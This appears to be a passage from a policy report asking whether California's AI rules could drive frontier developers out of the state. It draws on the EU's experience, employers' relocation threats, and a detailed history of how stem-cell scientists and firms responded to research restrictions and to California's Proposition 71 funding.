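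OpenAI also helped to write Adam's Law, a California law on chatbots named after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It requires chatbot companies to check users' ages, offer parental controls and provide crisis support, and makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output.

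People familiar with the talks told Forlini that they were sometimes heated, but OpenAI eventually supported the bill. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part, and Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. None of the companies needed to leave the state to influence the law.

Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53 before it passed, made the boldest request. After Governor Newsom set up a working group in September 2026 on strengthening California's AI laws, Anthropic wrote to him on 15 October to propose letting the attorney general ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). The court order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. Anthropic also wanted outside auditors to work inside the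 leading developers, and each large developer to produce a risk report at least every six months.

Anthropic asked its home state to create a power to halt research, even though research delays are the most likely reason for a developer to relocate. In its own recommendations on 20 October, OpenAI backed shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders to halt research.

Meta has relied more on election spending. In August 2025 it set up a political committee to support California candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. Google has been quieter about SB 53 than the other developers.

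### Why the developers might have stayed

One explanation is that the rules are light. SB 53 is a disclosure law, so large developers' willingness to accept it in 2026, its first year, shows almost nothing about how they would react to a much stricter law, such as one that capped training or required a three-month wait for approval.

The developers may also want uniform rules. Since other states have copied California's wording, OpenAI could influence laws elsewhere by improving SB 53. Its 2025 letter to Newsom and its 2026 proposal could both serve uniformity, though they seem opposed. Anthropic's promotion of a similar court-order power in Washington also fits this explanation, since a federal law would apply equally to its competitors.

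Developers may have had other motives. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and had good reason to appear cooperative. Stricter rules could also protect large developers from smaller competitors. For most of this period, developers could hope that Congress would override the state laws, which would have made an expensive move pointless. These explanations imply different responses to a stricter law, but the public record does not show which are correct.

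The record is also too short to show a gradual shift to other states, which might appear in job advertisements. California had 15.7 percent of American AI job advertisements in 2024, compared with 8.8 percent in Texas, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). A steady fall in California's share over several years, especially for research jobs at frontier developers, would suggest such a shift.

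### The billionaire tax

A proposed tax on billionaires had a more visible effect on California's technology founders than SB 53 did. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on most of a billionaire's wealth, including company shares. Californians rejected it in November 2026, according to *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* (Kaplow, 2026).

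Some founders left California before the vote on the proposed tax. It would have applied to anyone living there at the start of 2026, ten months before the election, so those who wanted to be sure of avoiding it had to leave before knowing whether it would pass. Someone with $200 billion would have owed about $10 billion.

Mossdorf reports that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved many companies to Nevada and Florida, including ones that managed their yachts and their stakes in a private airport terminal. Page also bought property in Miami, and the investor Peter Thiel moved his firm, Thiel Capital, there. Google's headquarters and laboratories stayed in California. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he was content to pay whatever tax the state chose, because Nvidia was in Silicon Valley for the talent.

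Page and Brin moved their residences because the tax would have depended on where they lived. Moving Google's researchers would have saved them nothing, so the episode can't show that laboratories are immobile. It does show that rich founders will act on a law that may never pass when billions of dollars are at stake, the deadline is early and the move is easy. A location-based rule on AI research could also have an early deadline, but a laboratory would be far harder to move than a holding company.

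Opponents of the tax had warned that it would drive wealthy people out of the state, and to some extent it did so even before the vote. But those departures are not losses to AI regulation, and a founder's move doesn't mean that the company's research has moved too.

### Europe

The European Union has regulated technology companies more heavily than any American state, so it offers a longer record of how frontier developers behave under rules they dislike. Nearly all of these developers do their main research outside Europe, which means a threat to leave is mostly a threat to stop offering their products there.

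In London in May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had "no plans to leave". It opened an office in Dublin later that year, followed by others in Paris, Brussels and Munich.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection regulator objected to how the company handled personal data. It restored the service four weeks later, once it had added privacy notices and controls.

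Developers have delayed products in Europe much more often than they have abandoned the market:

| Product | Developer | First public release | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard chatbot | Google | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Claude app | Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Meta AI assistant | Meta | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Llama 3.2 image models | Meta | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU-based users |
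| Sora video generator | OpenAI | December 2024 | February 2025 |

The AI Act cannot explain most of these delays, because its duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025. Irish regulators enforcing data protection law held up Bard and Meta's assistant. Companies also release products in stages for other reasons, such as translation and a shortage of computing power, so regulation probably did not cause all of the delay.

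In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty, but stayed in the European market.

Europe's experience suggests that developers are more likely to delay or withhold features from an American state than to leave it entirely. The EU did not get every product on time even with about 450 million people, and California has about 39 million. But a developer would find it awkward to withhold its best model from California, where its own engineers and many of its largest customers work.

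### Threats and exits

Companies have reasons to talk about leaving even when they don't intend to go. *Uneasy Terrain* (2000), by the labour researcher Kate Bronfenbrenner, examined more than 400 campaigns in 1998 and 1999 in which American workers voted on whether to form a union. More than half of the employers threatened to close all or part of the workplace if the union won. No more than about 3 percent carried out the threat.

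The threats still worked. Unions won 38 percent of the elections in which employers made them and 51 percent of the others. Employers may have fought hardest where they expected to win, which would explain some of the gap, but a threat is worth making if it takes almost no effort and might change the result. Employers made threats in 68 percent of campaigns in industries that could move, such as manufacturing, compared with 36 percent in industries like health care and retail. An outsider can therefore learn something from a threat about whether a firm could move, but much less about whether it will.

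The closure rate is not always so low. In an earlier study of campaigns from the mid-1990s, Bronfenbrenner found that about 15 percent of employers closed all or part of the workplace within two years of a union victory. Closing a plant is also a different decision from moving a laboratory, and five developers are too few to give a reliable relocation rate for developers.

Frontier developers have a mixed record of acting on warnings that they might leave or withhold products. Altman took back his remark about Europe. Within two months of the report that it might leave California, OpenAI promised to stay. Musk moved the headquarters of Tesla, SpaceX and X, as he had said he would. Meta carried out its threat to withhold its image models from Europe, and in August 2023 it began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law.

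Google got the outcome it wanted in California after removing links to Californian news sites for only a small share of users in the state. It removed them in April 2024, while the legislature was considering a bill that would have made the company pay for news. That August, Google agreed to help fund local journalism instead, and the bill did not pass.

A legislature should therefore take some of these threats seriously, particularly threats to withhold a single product or move a head office. Musk and Meta did those things while keeping most of their staff in place. None of these companies has yet carried out a threat to move a frontier laboratory to another state.

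## Did stem-cell scientists move when research rules and funding changed?

For most of the 2000s, American stem-cell scientists worked under research rules that some could have escaped by moving. Some states banned part of their work and others offered to pay for it, while the federal government funded only a narrow range of it. In surveys, many scientists said they expected to leave their institutions. But publication records show only small, brief changes in where they went, and American output recovered within a few years, apparently because scientists found private money and foreign collaborators.

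The stem-cell rules applied to research itself, so this case is better evidence about a limit on AI research done in a particular place than about a law like SB 53, which applies mainly to products.

### The federal limit and the state laws

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos five or six days old. They can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists hope to use them to treat illnesses such as type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Taking the cells normally destroys the embryo, so opponents liken it to abortion. The cells keep dividing in the laboratory, and scientists call the population grown from one embryo a line.

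Since 1996 Congress had barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, so the California company Geron paid for Thomson's work. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic biomedical research in the United States, proposed to pay for research on stem-cell lines that scientists had created with private money. In April 2001, after George W. Bush became president, the NIH cancelled its first meeting to review applications.

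On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a narrower policy, which allowed federal money to support research on lines that already existed, but not the creation of new lines or research on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* describes this as the first federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell (hESC) research. Many scientists still saw it as a restriction, because they had expected the more generous rules.

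The policy put no limits on private, state or local money, as Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells*. Bush had said that more than sixty stem-cell lines would qualify for federal funding, but five years later the NIH list had only 21. All of them had been grown on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. Laboratories also had to keep work on newer lines separate from anything the NIH had paid for. Arnold Kriegstein, who ran the stem-cell institute at the University of California, San Francisco, explained in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that his institute could have shared equipment only by accounting for every expense, so it chose to develop new facilities.

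President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, but the policy is still unsettled. In January 2026 the NIH stopped reviewing new lines while it considered how to rely less on embryonic cells, according to AABB's *NIH Pauses New hESC Registry Submissions, Seeks Input on Alternative Biotechnologies* (2026). Research using the 503 lines it had already approved can still receive funding.

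Several states went further than Bush. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) listed twelve states whose laws restricted hESC research or seemed likely to. Some of the laws applied to cloning embryos, which scientists hoped would produce cells matched to a patient.

| Rule | Where it applied in 2006 | How a scientist could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on federal funding | Whole country | Find private or state money, or move abroad |
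| Restriction on embryo research | Louisiana, Michigan, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, South Dakota | Move to another state |
| Restriction on cloning embryos for research | Arkansas, Indiana, Iowa, Michigan, North Dakota, South Dakota, Virginia | Move to another state, or work without cloning |
| Restriction on state funding | Arizona, Indiana, Michigan, Nebraska | Find other money |

Most of these states had few stem-cell scientists to lose. Furman and colleagues note that states with strong life sciences tended to pass permissive laws. Michigan and Pennsylvania were exceptions, with restrictive laws despite their large biomedical communities. Pennsylvania's law dates from 1989, nine years before Thomson's discovery, and makes certain experiments on an "unborn child" a felony.

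California offered by far the most money. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised about $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research over ten years. Lawsuits then stopped the state from selling the bonds, and its new stem-cell agency did not make its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006. Connecticut promised $100 million over ten years, and New Jersey, Illinois and Maryland each promised $20 million or less. Massachusetts passed a law confirming that the research was legal but offered no money.

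### What scientists expected to do

Newspapers were soon predicting a "gold rush" to California. Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, wanted to find out whether scientists intended to go. In September and October 2005 he invited 1,033 stem-cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes to take an online survey, and 365 gave usable answers. Of these, 265 worked with human embryonic stem cells or expected to. In January 2006 he put similar questions to 3,751 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields, and 1,029 gave usable answers.

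Among laboratory heads, 34 percent of stem-cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 percent of other scientists. Laboratory heads matter most to a state because they attract younger scientists. In both groups, most postdoctoral researchers and graduate students expected to leave, as people at that stage usually do.

Differences in age and tenure, rather than policy, explain part of the gap between the laboratory heads. The stem-cell scientists were younger, and 48 percent had tenure, compared with 72 percent of the others. When Levine compared people of similar age, tenure and background, working on stem cells no longer made a statistically significant difference on its own.

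Levine asked scientists to rate their likelihood of leaving from one to ten. Working in a restrictive state added about 1.1 points to a stem-cell scientist's answer, beyond its effect on other biomedical scientists. That is a substantial effect, about the same as the difference between being over 55 and being under 36. But the estimate is imprecise. Roughly 44 of the stem-cell laboratory heads worked in restrictive states, and the margin of error runs from almost zero to more than two points. Supportive states seemed to make scientists slightly less likely to leave, but that result was not statistically significant.

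Levine concluded that policy was a key reason stem-cell scientists were more willing to move, but the size of the effect suggests it played a smaller role. Only about a fifth of the stem-cell laboratory heads worked in restrictive states, so an extra 1.1 points there would raise the average for the whole group by about a quarter of a point.

He also asked what would influence a decision to move. Laboratory heads gave the highest ratings to a strong network of collaborators and good facilities. When they had to choose a single factor, 37 percent chose collaborators and 15 percent chose state funding for stem-cell research. Among younger scientists, 35 percent chose the chance of tenure and 11 percent chose state funding. The importance of collaborators fits with the benefits of clustering that Moretti found among inventors, and it favoured California and Massachusetts regardless of their laws.

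Levine's respondents nonetheless strongly preferred some of the supportive states. The table shows how many scientists placed each state among the three where they would most like to work.

| State | hESC scientists | Other biomedical scientists | Policy in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 89% | 47% | Supportive |
| Massachusetts | 62% | 27% | Supportive |
| New York | 22% | 18% | Neutral |
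| New Jersey | 15% | 4% | Supportive |
| Washington | 11% | 16% | Neutral |
| Connecticut | 8% | 5% | Supportive |
| Pennsylvania | 5% | 11% | Restrictive |
| Illinois | 4% | 7% | Supportive |
| Texas | 3% | 10% | Neutral |
| Michigan | 3% | 7% | Restrictive |

The wording of the question may have exaggerated the difference. Levine asked the stem-cell scientists where they would like to study human embryonic stem cells, which would remind them of the politics, but asked the other group only about research in their own field. Even so, liking California's weather or universities can't explain why stem-cell scientists chose the state nearly twice as often as the other group did.

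The conference paper *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences* (Levine 2007) compared the states chosen by human embryonic stem cell scientists with those chosen by other scientists, excluding each scientist's home state. Supportive states made up 66 percent of the stem cell scientists' choices and 32 percent of the others'. Levine estimated that a supportive policy widened the gap between the two groups by ten or eleven percentage points, after accounting for factors such as the state's NIH funding. The estimate is based on 19 states, only five of them supportive, but Levine found that it held up without California.

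A policy can attract only people who know about it. In 2005, 91 percent of the stem-cell scientists knew about California's efforts to support their field, but only 20 percent knew about Connecticut's, even though Connecticut had just promised $100 million. Scientists who knew about California's efforts were 35 percentage points more likely to place the state in their top three, though some of them had probably learned about these efforts because they already wanted to live there.

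Levine's *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012) again found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where scientists wanted to work, "at least early in the development of the field". It concluded that supportive policies may help a state recruit scientists, at least where federal money is restricted.

*Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (Levine, 2006) also covered job offers. According to Capitol Weekly, stem-cell scientists were 1.6 times as likely as other biomedical scientists to have had an offer in the previous year and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. A third of the domestic offers came from California and about a tenth from Massachusetts.

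Californian institutions made those offers before the state had paid out any of the Proposition 71 money. They may have been hiring in anticipation of it, or hiring anyway because the field was growing. Levine told Capitol Weekly that policy had probably played a part but that the survey did not prove Proposition 71 was the cause. The survey also did not record how many scientists accepted, so the offers show only what employers wanted.

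### Where scientists went

Levine surveyed his respondents only once and did not track who later left. Publication records can show such moves because papers normally list each author's institution. In 2021 two researchers used these affiliations to trace moves between 1998 and 2008, drawing on MEDLINE, a public index of more than 26 million publications, mostly in the life sciences.

They first separated scientists who share a name, then matched each affiliation to a city. For each year, they compared where a scientist had published from in the two years before and the two years after. If someone's papers came from Ann Arbor in 2001 and 2002 and from San Francisco in 2004 and 2005, they counted a move in 2003.

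The researchers then sorted the scientists into four groups, according to how much the stem-cell rules were likely to affect them. They did this by searching the titles and abstracts of their papers:

- The hESC scientists, the most exposed group, had mentioned both stem cells and human embryos.
- Other embryonic stem-cell scientists had mentioned stem cells and embryos, but not human ones. Many of them could have been working with mice.
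- Other stem-cell scientists had mentioned stem cells but not embryos.
- The comparison group had never mentioned stem cells or worked with anyone who had.

The researchers put any scientist who fit several groups in the most exposed one. Because papers appear long after the work begins, they counted people as hESC scientists from three years before they published on the subject. Their estimates also accounted for each scientist's productivity, career stage and home state.

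Between 2002 and 2008, scientists in all three stem-cell groups were 15 to 33 percent more likely than the comparison group to work in states that had declared their support. hESC scientists in supportive states were also less likely to move than those elsewhere. But when hESC scientists moved, they were no more likely than other life scientists to choose a supportive state.

Bush's announcement had at most a brief effect on moves abroad. Until 2002, hESC scientists who changed city were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists who did. The proportion going abroad jumped in 2003, quickly fell back, and was lower than among the other life scientists after 2005. The 2003 rise could be chance, since the margins of error overlap. It stands out more when the hESC scientists are compared only with other stem-cell scientists, but a rise in a single year is weak evidence that many left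 because of the announcement.

The results for California are stronger. Among hESC scientists who moved to a different city, about 5 percent went to California in 2003. The share rose to 12 percent in 2006, after voters approved Proposition 71, and then returned to about 7 percent, the average for other life scientists. The rise from the 2002 low was statistically significant. After the vote, hESC scientists already in California also became less likely to leave.

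The 12 percent is a share of the hESC scientists who lived outside California and moved to another city, not of all hESC scientists. If, for example, 1,000 hESC scientists worked outside California and 80 of them changed city in a given year, 5 percent would be four people and 12 percent would be about ten. With numbers that small, a few appointments at one new institute could produce most of the rise.

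California's share and the foreign share also depend on each other, because both are shares of the same pool of moves. If fewer scientists go abroad, California's share rises even if the number moving to California stays the same. This could explain part of the increase after 2003, but only an enormous fall in foreign moves could explain all of it.

A study of moves would also miss the policy's effect on decisions to stay, and many of the scientists were already where they wanted to be. Someone at Stanford, for example, had no need to move in 2004. But supportive laws do not explain all of the concentration of scientists in supportive states. A state with many stem-cell scientists has more people to lobby for such a law, and California and Massachusetts had strong universities and biotechnology industries long before 2001.

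The method would also miss anyone who gave up hESC research before publishing. A young scientist in Michigan who did so because of the state's law would never have entered the most exposed group. Only 1.8 to 2.7 percent of the stem-cell scientists worked for companies, so their moves were mostly individual career decisions, unlike a company's decision to move a laboratory.

### Why the surveys and the records differ

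In Levine's survey, 57 percent of hESC scientists named California as the state where they most wanted to work. In the publication records, California's share of movers never rose far above 10 percent. The two figures measure different things, since respondents could choose any state without needing a job there, but a legislature relying on the survey alone would have expected much more migration.

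Scientists can easily say they would prefer to work elsewhere, but moving can mean selling a house and finding work for a spouse. *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility* cites a large study in which researchers were significantly less likely to relocate if they had recently won competitive funding or had children in high school. Recent funding would have discouraged some of the scientists that states most wanted from moving. A laboratory head who had just won a large NIH grant had less reason to start again elsewhere, even if the grant did not cover the newest cell lines.

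Oliver Brüstle, a stem-cell scientist at the University of Bonn, worked under German rules that were stricter than Bush's. German law prohibited creating new lines and allowed research only on foreign lines created before 2002. Brüstle told Russo (2005), in *Follow the Money*, that he thought about leaving "every day," but he stayed in Bonn.

Some scientists left, including prominent ones. Roger Pedersen moved from the University of California, San Francisco, to Britain in 2001, citing political uncertainty, though he had decided to go before Bush announced the policy. Capitol Weekly reported that the University of Michigan's stem-cell centre lost several researchers after the state restricted their work. Losing a few researchers can badly hurt a small centre, because scientists care so much about having good collaborators nearby, but the loss may hardly show up in national figures.

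Levine's survey is therefore a better guide to which states scientists found attractive than to how many would move. It correctly identified California as the favourite, and the publication records show a temporary rise in moves there. The same caution applies to any survey in which AI researchers say they would leave a state that restricted their work.

### Changing the work instead

A scientist who did not move under the federal limit could look for private money, work with a foreign laboratory, or stick to experiments that the NIH would fund. Studies of research output suggest that many did at least one of these.

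Furman and colleagues tried to estimate how much the 2001 policy had reduced American research on human embryonic stem cells (hESCs). They counted separately how often American and foreign authors later cited 16 early hESC papers. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also became a major field after a discovery in 1998. Bush's policy did not apply to RNA interference, so they used that field to estimate how America's share of hESC research might have developed without the policy.

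On this measure, American hESC research fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The shortfall shrank from 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 to 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The early part of the estimated shortfall is hard to attribute to the policy alone. American output in 2001 was already about half the expected level, but Bush didn't announce the policy until August of that year, and Furman and colleagues assume that research takes six months to a year to reach publication. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged scientists before the announcement. That uncertainty would hardly have had time to halve a whole year's output, so something else probably contributed.

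When they used other stem-cell research as the comparison, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They trusted this result less because scientists could easily switch from embryonic to adult or animal cells. But if many Americans had switched, the gap between the two fields should have grown. The smaller gap suggests either that the policy also hurt other stem-cell research, perhaps in laboratories that did both, or that the main estimate is too high.

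*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect on the total amount of American hESC research. It counted 1,847 hESC papers published up to 2010, rather than citations to a few early papers. American scientists contributed to 34 percent of them, about the same as their share of papers on RNA interference (34 percent) and other stem cells (31 percent).

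The two results are closer than they seem, because Vakili and colleagues also found a lag in the early 2000s, followed by a recovery. Their count is probably the better guide to the whole decade, since a paper can cite Thomson's discovery without using human embryonic cells. It is much less informative about the first few years, because scientists worldwide published only 42 hESC papers in the five years after that discovery.

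Wealthy universities recovered fastest. Furman and colleagues estimated that output fell by about 33 percent at the top 25 American universities and by 46 percent at other American institutions. The top universities almost fully recovered within a few years, but the others recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its hESC work physically separate from federally funded research. State grants can't explain the start of the recovery, because very little of that money had arrived by 2004.

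Hiring could explain some of this pattern. If Harvard recruited a scientist from a poorer university, its output would rise even if no one already there worked differently. Vakili and colleagues found a similar concentration by state. Publications grew quickly after 2007 in the states that had funded the research early and declined in the states that never funded it. Neither study followed individual scientists, so that growth might have come from new arrivals or from more work by people who already lived there. The MEDLINE records suggest that new arrivals probably accounted for the smaller part of the growth.

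Foreign collaboration is a clearer alternative to moving. Furman and colleagues found that joint papers by American and foreign scientists dropped in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy afterwards, while papers by Americans alone were affected more. According to Vakili and colleagues, almost 30 percent of American hESC papers had a foreign co-author. Between 2002 and 2010, American hESC scientists worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive countries. The ratio was 1.5 in the other two fields, so the hESC scientists' preference for countries like Britain, Canada and Israel was probably partly a response to the rules.

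Scientists also changed which experiments they did. In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, Moon and Cho looked separately at the creation of new cell lines, which federal money could not support. Vakili and colleagues report that Moon and Cho found American scientists' performance in that work fell by about 6 percent relative to their human embryonic stem cell research as a whole. Creating lines accounted for less than a tenth of papers in the field, so the loss barely affected the total.

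Most scientists kept using the lines that the NIH had approved, even when they had money to use others. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* examined 185 hESC studies, published between 2008 and 2011, that California's stem-cell agency helped fund. Of these, 171 used at least one of the formerly approved lines, and 143 used no others. Many of the studies also had NIH money, which might explain the choice, but 63 of the 75 without it still used an approved line. A scientist who was content with those lines had little reason to move because of the federal limit.

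For people who objected to destroying embryos, growth in this research abroad still offset part of the American limit's benefit. Economists call the share of a rule's benefit lost in this way leakage. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working on regenerative medicine saw American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. Moon and Cho found that countries with flexible rules put more effort into creating new stem-cell lines after 2001, especially between 2002 and 2005. That work could grow without American scientists moving abroad, because foreign laboratories had their own staff and funding from their own governments.

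## Did state money draw stem-cell laboratories and firms?

Proposition 71 helped California recruit stem-cell scientists, but the record contains only one clear case of a company moving its headquarters there from another state, and that company kept its old laboratories open. Most of these recruits worked at universities or non-profit institutes and depended on grants.

### How California spent the money

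Proposition 71 set up a state agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), to award the $3 billion. Taxpayer groups and opponents of abortion soon sued. They argued that the state constitution barred an unelected committee from handing out tax money, and that some of the committee's members worked for universities that could receive grants. The lawsuits failed, but California did not sell its first stem-cell bonds until October 2007, nearly three years after the vote (Lytal 2020, *California's biggest stem cell experiment*). Until then, CIRM relied on loans from the state's general fund and help from wealthy supporters.

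California seems to have lost two prominent scientists because of the delay. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, married geneticists at the National Cancer Institute, had considered Stanford but said in November 2005 that they would go to Singapore. They wrote in an email that they would have come to Stanford "if the Proposition 71 money were in hand", according to California Healthline's *Scientists Concerned About Delays of Proposition 71 Funds Choose Singapore Lab*. Their laboratory and staff would have cost $1.4 million a year for about a decade, less than half of one percent of the $3 billion. Singapore also had looser research rules than American programmes, but they gave the missing money as their reason. In 2011 they moved to Houston with recruitment money from a Texas cancer fund that the state had partly modelled on CIRM.

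By the end of 2018, CIRM had committed $2.67 billion in grants, in 2017 dollars. This figure comes from *Economic Impacts of the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM)* (Wei and Rose, 2019), a study that CIRM paid for.

| Purpose | CIRM grants | Matching money from recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and testing treatments | $984 million | $428 million |
| Basic research | $930 million | $33 million |
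| Buildings and other infrastructure | $524 million | $529 million |
| Education and training | $231 million | $8 million |

The buildings were partly a response to the federal limit. Californian scientists worried that federal law would keep stem-cell research out of any building that federal money had helped pay for, according to *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2013), a review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. In May 2008 CIRM awarded $271 million to 12 institutions for new laboratories. The institutions promised about $560 million more for construction and another $322.5 million for recruiting faculty and related costs, according to CIRM's *California Stem Cell Agency, Donors and 12 California Institutions Commit $1.1 Billion* (2008).

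The 12 institutions already had 826 stem-cell researchers, and CIRM (2008) expected their new buildings to hold 2,209. Berkeley planned to go from 28 to 224. These projections measure capacity, and a university could fill much of the new space with students and postdoctoral researchers already in California. By the time the University of Southern California (USC) opened its building in 2010, President Obama had lifted the federal restriction that had made separate laboratories so useful.

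### Who came to California

*Migration of Stem Cell Researchers to California* (2008), from the California State Controller's Office, is CIRM's May 2008 list of scientists who had moved to California since January 2005. It contains 58 researchers at universities, hospitals and institutes, one of whom appears twice, along with two companies and two scientists who joined companies. Fourteen of the 58 had CIRM grants at the time, and the others had applications pending.

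The list is weak evidence that Proposition 71 caused the moves, because it has no comparison group. California universities hire scientists from other states every year, and stem-cell research was growing quickly everywhere. To judge the effect of the money, a researcher would need to know how many stem-cell scientists moved to Massachusetts or New York in the same period, or how many scientists in other fields moved to California.

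The list also omits scientists who left California. If 40 stem-cell scientists had moved away in those years, the state's net gain would have been only 18. The list doesn't give dates either, and someone who started a job in January 2005 had probably accepted it before the vote in November 2004.

Even scientists who came to California did not always give up their laboratories elsewhere. James Thomson, who first isolated human embryonic stem cells, took a part-time post at Santa Barbara but kept his laboratory in Wisconsin. Shinya Yamanaka, who had found a way to make adult mouse cells behave like embryonic ones, opened a laboratory in San Francisco but also kept one in Kyoto. Spencer Michels reported for PBS that Yamanaka came to use human embryonic cells, which he could not do in Japan. Japan's rules may therefore have mattered to him as much as California's money.

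But few of the 58 were escaping a state ban. Eleven came from Massachusetts and eight from Maryland, both of which supported the research, and twelve came from abroad. Only four came from Michigan or Louisiana, which restricted research on embryos. This suggests that California gained mostly by outbidding other strong research centres. It doesn't show that the restrictive laws had no effect, since the states that passed them already had few stem-cell scientists.

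A state that recruits one laboratory head may gain several researchers. When Jan Nolta left Washington University in St. Louis for the University of California, Davis, two members of her laboratory and another Washington University scientist also went to Davis. Peter Donovan left Johns Hopkins for Irvine, and two people from his laboratory took jobs in California, though one went to Los Angeles.

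The 58 newcomers equaled about 7 percent of the researchers already working at CIRM's 12 institutions, a useful gain over three years but much smaller than the gold rush newspapers described. The MEDLINE records, which do have a comparison group, also show only a brief rise in moves to California.

CIRM's own directors thought the agency had attracted too few senior scientists. William Brody, a director who had been president of Johns Hopkins in 2004, recalled people there fearing a "big sucking sound for the senior people", which he said had mostly not happened (California Stem Cell Report, *USC vs. UC San Diego*, 2019). Brody was arguing for a new recruitment programme, so he had a reason to play down what California had already achieved.

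That programme, which the board approved in 2009, eventually paid about $47 million to bring in nine scientists, or $5.2 million each. CIRM had approved at least 13 awards by May 2014, so some were evidently not taken up. Richard Gregory of Harvard, for example, was due to move to Santa Cruz but is not among the nine.

One recruit, the kidney researcher Andrew McMahon, left Harvard to run USC's stem-cell centre with a $5.7 million award. The NIH had considered his plan to study kidney repair in adults too risky to fund. McMahon told Lytal that there were "a whole host of factors in a move", including the chance to build up a centre. The award was probably necessary for the new research, but the move also gave him a bigger job.

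Large grants did not always keep people in the state. Renee Reijo Pera had won $24.4 million from CIRM by 2013, when she left Stanford to become a vice president at Montana State University. Jeff Sheehy, a CIRM director who opposed expanding the recruitment programme, complained that its awards were adding to inflation in stem-cell science. If he was right, some of the money raised the cost of recruiting scientists who would have come to California for less.

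### Which companies moved

Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company that worked on human embryonic stem cells, is the one clear case of a company moving its headquarters to California. It announced a California laboratory in October 2004, before the vote on Proposition 71, and gave the state's support for the research as its reason, according to Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell study may get £1.6bn* (2004). In February 2006 it opened a 15,000-square-foot site in Alameda, two thirds of which was a laboratory designed to make cells for use in patients, according to Advanced Cell Technology's *Leading Stem Cell Company Launches Research Facility In California* (2006).

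Three weeks later the company moved its headquarters to Alameda. Its original laboratories in Worcester, Massachusetts, would keep operating under their existing head, Robert Lanza, according to Advanced Cell Technology (2006). The company had therefore added a laboratory without moving its existing research.

William Caldwell, the chief executive, said he expected California to be the industry's hub for the next ten years. He said the company's business plan "does not depend on actual money coming in from Prop. 71", according to California Healthline's *Klein*, but he hoped to work with the research institutes that the state was going to fund. The company wanted to be near other people in the field, an agglomeration motive that came indirectly from the subsidy.

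The move did not last. McBride reported in *ACT to Vacate Facilities in Boston and California* that the company let its Alameda lease run out and gave up laboratories in Boston to save money, but stayed in Worcester and Los Angeles. It later issued its announcements from Marlborough, Massachusetts.

The other company on CIRM's list, Stem Cell Sciences, was expanding into California from Britain. CIRM described these companies as "representative", so there may have been others, but it would probably have included any bigger relocation to advertise its success.

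One reason so few companies came is that the federal limit applied only to federal money, so a company with private investors could do the same work in Massachusetts. Another is that CIRM had little to offer companies at first. All the grants it had approved by May 2008, worth more than $530 million, went to universities and other non-profit institutions, and its recruitment awards were never open to businesses. The MEDLINE study provides little evidence about companies, because so few of its hESC scientists worked for them.

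CIRM's job figures also do not show whether employers moved. Wei and Rose estimated that CIRM and related spending created 56,549 full-time jobs in California, but this total adds up jobs over many years. Lytal gives the annual average as 2,974. The Institute of Medicine's *CIRM's Initial Processes and Funding Model* (2013) accepted a similar earlier estimate of 3,400 jobs, out of about 16 million in the state, but concluded that nobody could yet estimate the long-term effect reliably.

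Both figures come from tracing how the money moved through the economy, so they would be just as high if every scientist had already lived in California. John Matsusaka, a USC economist who did not work on the study, told CapRadio that such research money goes to skilled workers who already have jobs.

### Subsidies for biotech employers

*State incentives for innovation, star scientists and jobs* (Moretti and Wilson, 2014) provides better evidence about companies. Several American states introduced subsidies for biotech employers at different times. Moretti and Wilson compared changes in the number of star scientists in those states with changes in states without the subsidies. This removes the effect of national growth in biotech, but it could still mislead if states tended to introduce subsidies just as their own biotech industries were starting to grow quickly.

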